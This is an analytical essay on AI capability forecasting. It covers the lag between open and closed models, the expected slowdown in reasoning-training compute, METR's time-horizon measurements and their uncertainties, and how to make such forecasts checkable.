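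Other measures leave the question open. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was four to five points behind Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in the September data, which is too old to include Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cyberattacks are a harder test, since Mythos Preview stood out there and Kimi K3 was far behind. Someone who took "match" to mean matching Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, and counted from June, would have to wait until February 2027 to settle the question.

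### The slowdown in reasoning training

In May 2025 the analyst Josh You argued in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* that growth in the computing used for reasoning training would soon slow. An OpenAI chart implied that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and the two models came out only about four months apart. The computing used for whole training runs was growing only about fourfold a year, and reasoning training is part of that total, so it can't grow faster than the total for long.

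If the largest training runs use F times as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage, and that stage grows tenfold every m months, the two meet after

t = log₁₀ F / (12/m − log₁₀ 4) years.

Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations and that the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶. At 10²⁶, the largest runs would have used about 170 times as much compute. If the compute used for reinforcement learning grew tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up in 8 to 15 months, and its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's Josh You expected this to happen by 2026 and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

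The Lowdown Blog's *AI Reasoning Model Gains May Slow By 2026 Due To Costs, Computing* (2025) reported these growth rates as gains in performance, but they measure growth in computing. The difference matters when checking the forecast, which allowed that models might keep improving quickly after growth in computing slowed, if most of the earlier progress had come from better data or algorithms. A shortage of suitable problems and the cost of all the experiments behind a successful run were among the reasons to expect an earlier slowdown.

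Others also expected reinforcement learning to make a large difference for a limited time. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for models reaching 8-hour tasks by August 2025, mainly because developers were scaling up this training so fast, but models did not reach that level. METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, without any very large jumps. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

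Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 12 / log₂ 10 = 3.6 months. METR reported the same rate in November 2026, so the slowdown had not shown up by then. In April, Epoch AI had also found faster progress since reasoning models appeared, on three of the four measures it tested. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further.

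You may still have been right about computing. The leading companies don't publish how much computing they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether its growth slowed. If it did, better algorithms, or research that AI itself sped up, made up for the loss. The forecast for 2027 can't be checked yet.

### METR's November report

Kinniment and colleagues published the 3.6-month figure on 20 November, using tasks much longer than those in METR's earlier set. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is close to three and a half working days, although a report by The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), calls it about a working week.

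Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast this number in January 2026, when the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, because METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure is close to the January median, so the forecast looks better now than it did in March.

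These figures also show why METR warns that abilities are getting harder to measure. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in the autumn would mean a doubling every six to eight months, not every 3.6. But METR used different tasks for the two measurements, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the older tasks were long enough to challenge that model. Paying people to do long tasks is also expensive, so METR has to estimate how long people would take on most of the tasks in the new set.

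An error in those times affects the horizon more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting the attempts that people failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

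If every recorded human time is too low by the same factor, every model's horizon is too low by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. If the true time is proportional to the recorded time raised to the power b, the true doubling time is the measured one divided by b, so b = 1.1 would reduce a measured 3.6 months to 3.3. This could happen if METR's strongest professionals took the hardest tasks, because they would finish them faster than a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

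Tasks without a checkable answer are even harder to chart. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and METR has too few of them to fit a trend.

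### From months to task lengths

A lag in months says little about how different two models are unless one also knows how fast the frontier is moving. If the closed frontier's time horizon doubles every d months, and the best open model is where closed models were L months ago, the closed horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/d).

In September 2026, Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, with the time horizon of closed models doubling every 5.5 months. The closed horizon is therefore 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times the open one, the ratio Mozilla published. With METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2^(4.4/3.6) = 2.33.

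| Lag | Closed horizon as a multiple of the open one, doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Open horizon if the closed one is 27 hours, at the 3.6-month rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Progress Index, 3 December) | 1.47 | 1.80 | 15.0 hours |
| 4.4 months (Mozilla) | 1.74 | 2.33 | 11.6 hours |
| 7.5 months (median catch-up time on the ECI) | 2.57 | 4.24 | 6.4 hours |

The top and bottom rows use lags from other scales, so they are illustrations, not measurements of time horizons. If the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, open developers would have to cut their lag from 4.4 months to 2.9 to keep the ratio at 1.74. The difference in what the models can do can therefore grow even when the lag stays the same.

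Mozilla's arithmetic is correct, but its fit, which it calls a simplified reproduction, is less certain than two decimal places suggest. Its example of a closed model is Opus 4.6, which was seven months old by then. METR had listed only a handful of open models by May 2026, most recently Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, so the trend for open models probably rests on very few data points.

Mozilla also gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. If both of its trends continued, the gap would shrink by 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 doublings a month, and the initial gap of 0.8 doublings would close in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. If METR's 3.6 months were used in place of 5.5, the gap would slowly widen instead, so the forecast is not much use.

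Mozilla's advice that either model can handle tasks under eight hours and neither can handle tasks over twelve is also too simple. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 1.74 puts the open model's horizon at about seven hours, and the model would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. Success also doesn't stop suddenly beyond the horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

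Equal ratios of human time don't always mean equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were of nearly the same difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, so the conversion is more reasonable for today's models than for those of a few years ago.

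Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal units like degrees Celsius. A lag avoids part of this problem because it depends only on which model scored higher and when, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. Converting the lag into points or task lengths brings the problem back.

### Forecasts of real work

The widest disagreement is about what time horizons imply for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons Naam derived from the same models' ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

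Part of that difference comes from the extrapolation rather than the messiness of real work. Naam's conversion gives a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September. METR's highest figure for public models in November was about the same, at 27 hours, but for 50% success. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the conversion overshoots the results on METR's own test too.

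A large gap would remain even with a better conversion. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while an employee's task often depends on old conversations and a familiar code base. METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. OpenAI has also said its models do worse on its own employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam found that the real-world horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is a good reason not to turn 3.6 months into a forecast for office work.

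### Making a forecast checkable

Dborin's two results used the same website and the same definition of lag but differed by five months. A useful forecast therefore has to specify the index, its version, and whether it concerns the look-back lag or the catch-up time. It should also define a release, since Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eleven days before publishing the weights. A quarterly average is a better target than the value on a single day, because new open leaders have arrived about every 55 days and the choice of date alone can shift the result by nearly two months.

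Forecasters need to estimate separately whether an open developer will have trained a model and whether it will have published the weights, because news can change one probability without changing the other. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that an open developer will have trained a model as good as Fable 5.2 by a certain date, and a 60% chance that a developer that has done so will also have published the weights by then, the chance that anyone can download such a model is 48%. The US chip rule of November lowers the chance that the model will have been trained, while a decision like OpenAI's to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra affects only the chance that a trained model will be released.

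Forecasts about the best model in existence lag if they rely on public releases. By 23 September, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on its performance at speeding up the training of a small language model and on information Anthropic supplied. That judgement became public 47 days later, on 9 November. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 35% in 47 days. The true delay is longer because Anthropic had the model before METR did, and outsiders have little information with which to correct for it. In METR's later study of the company, Anthropic removed details that it said could help other developers move faster.
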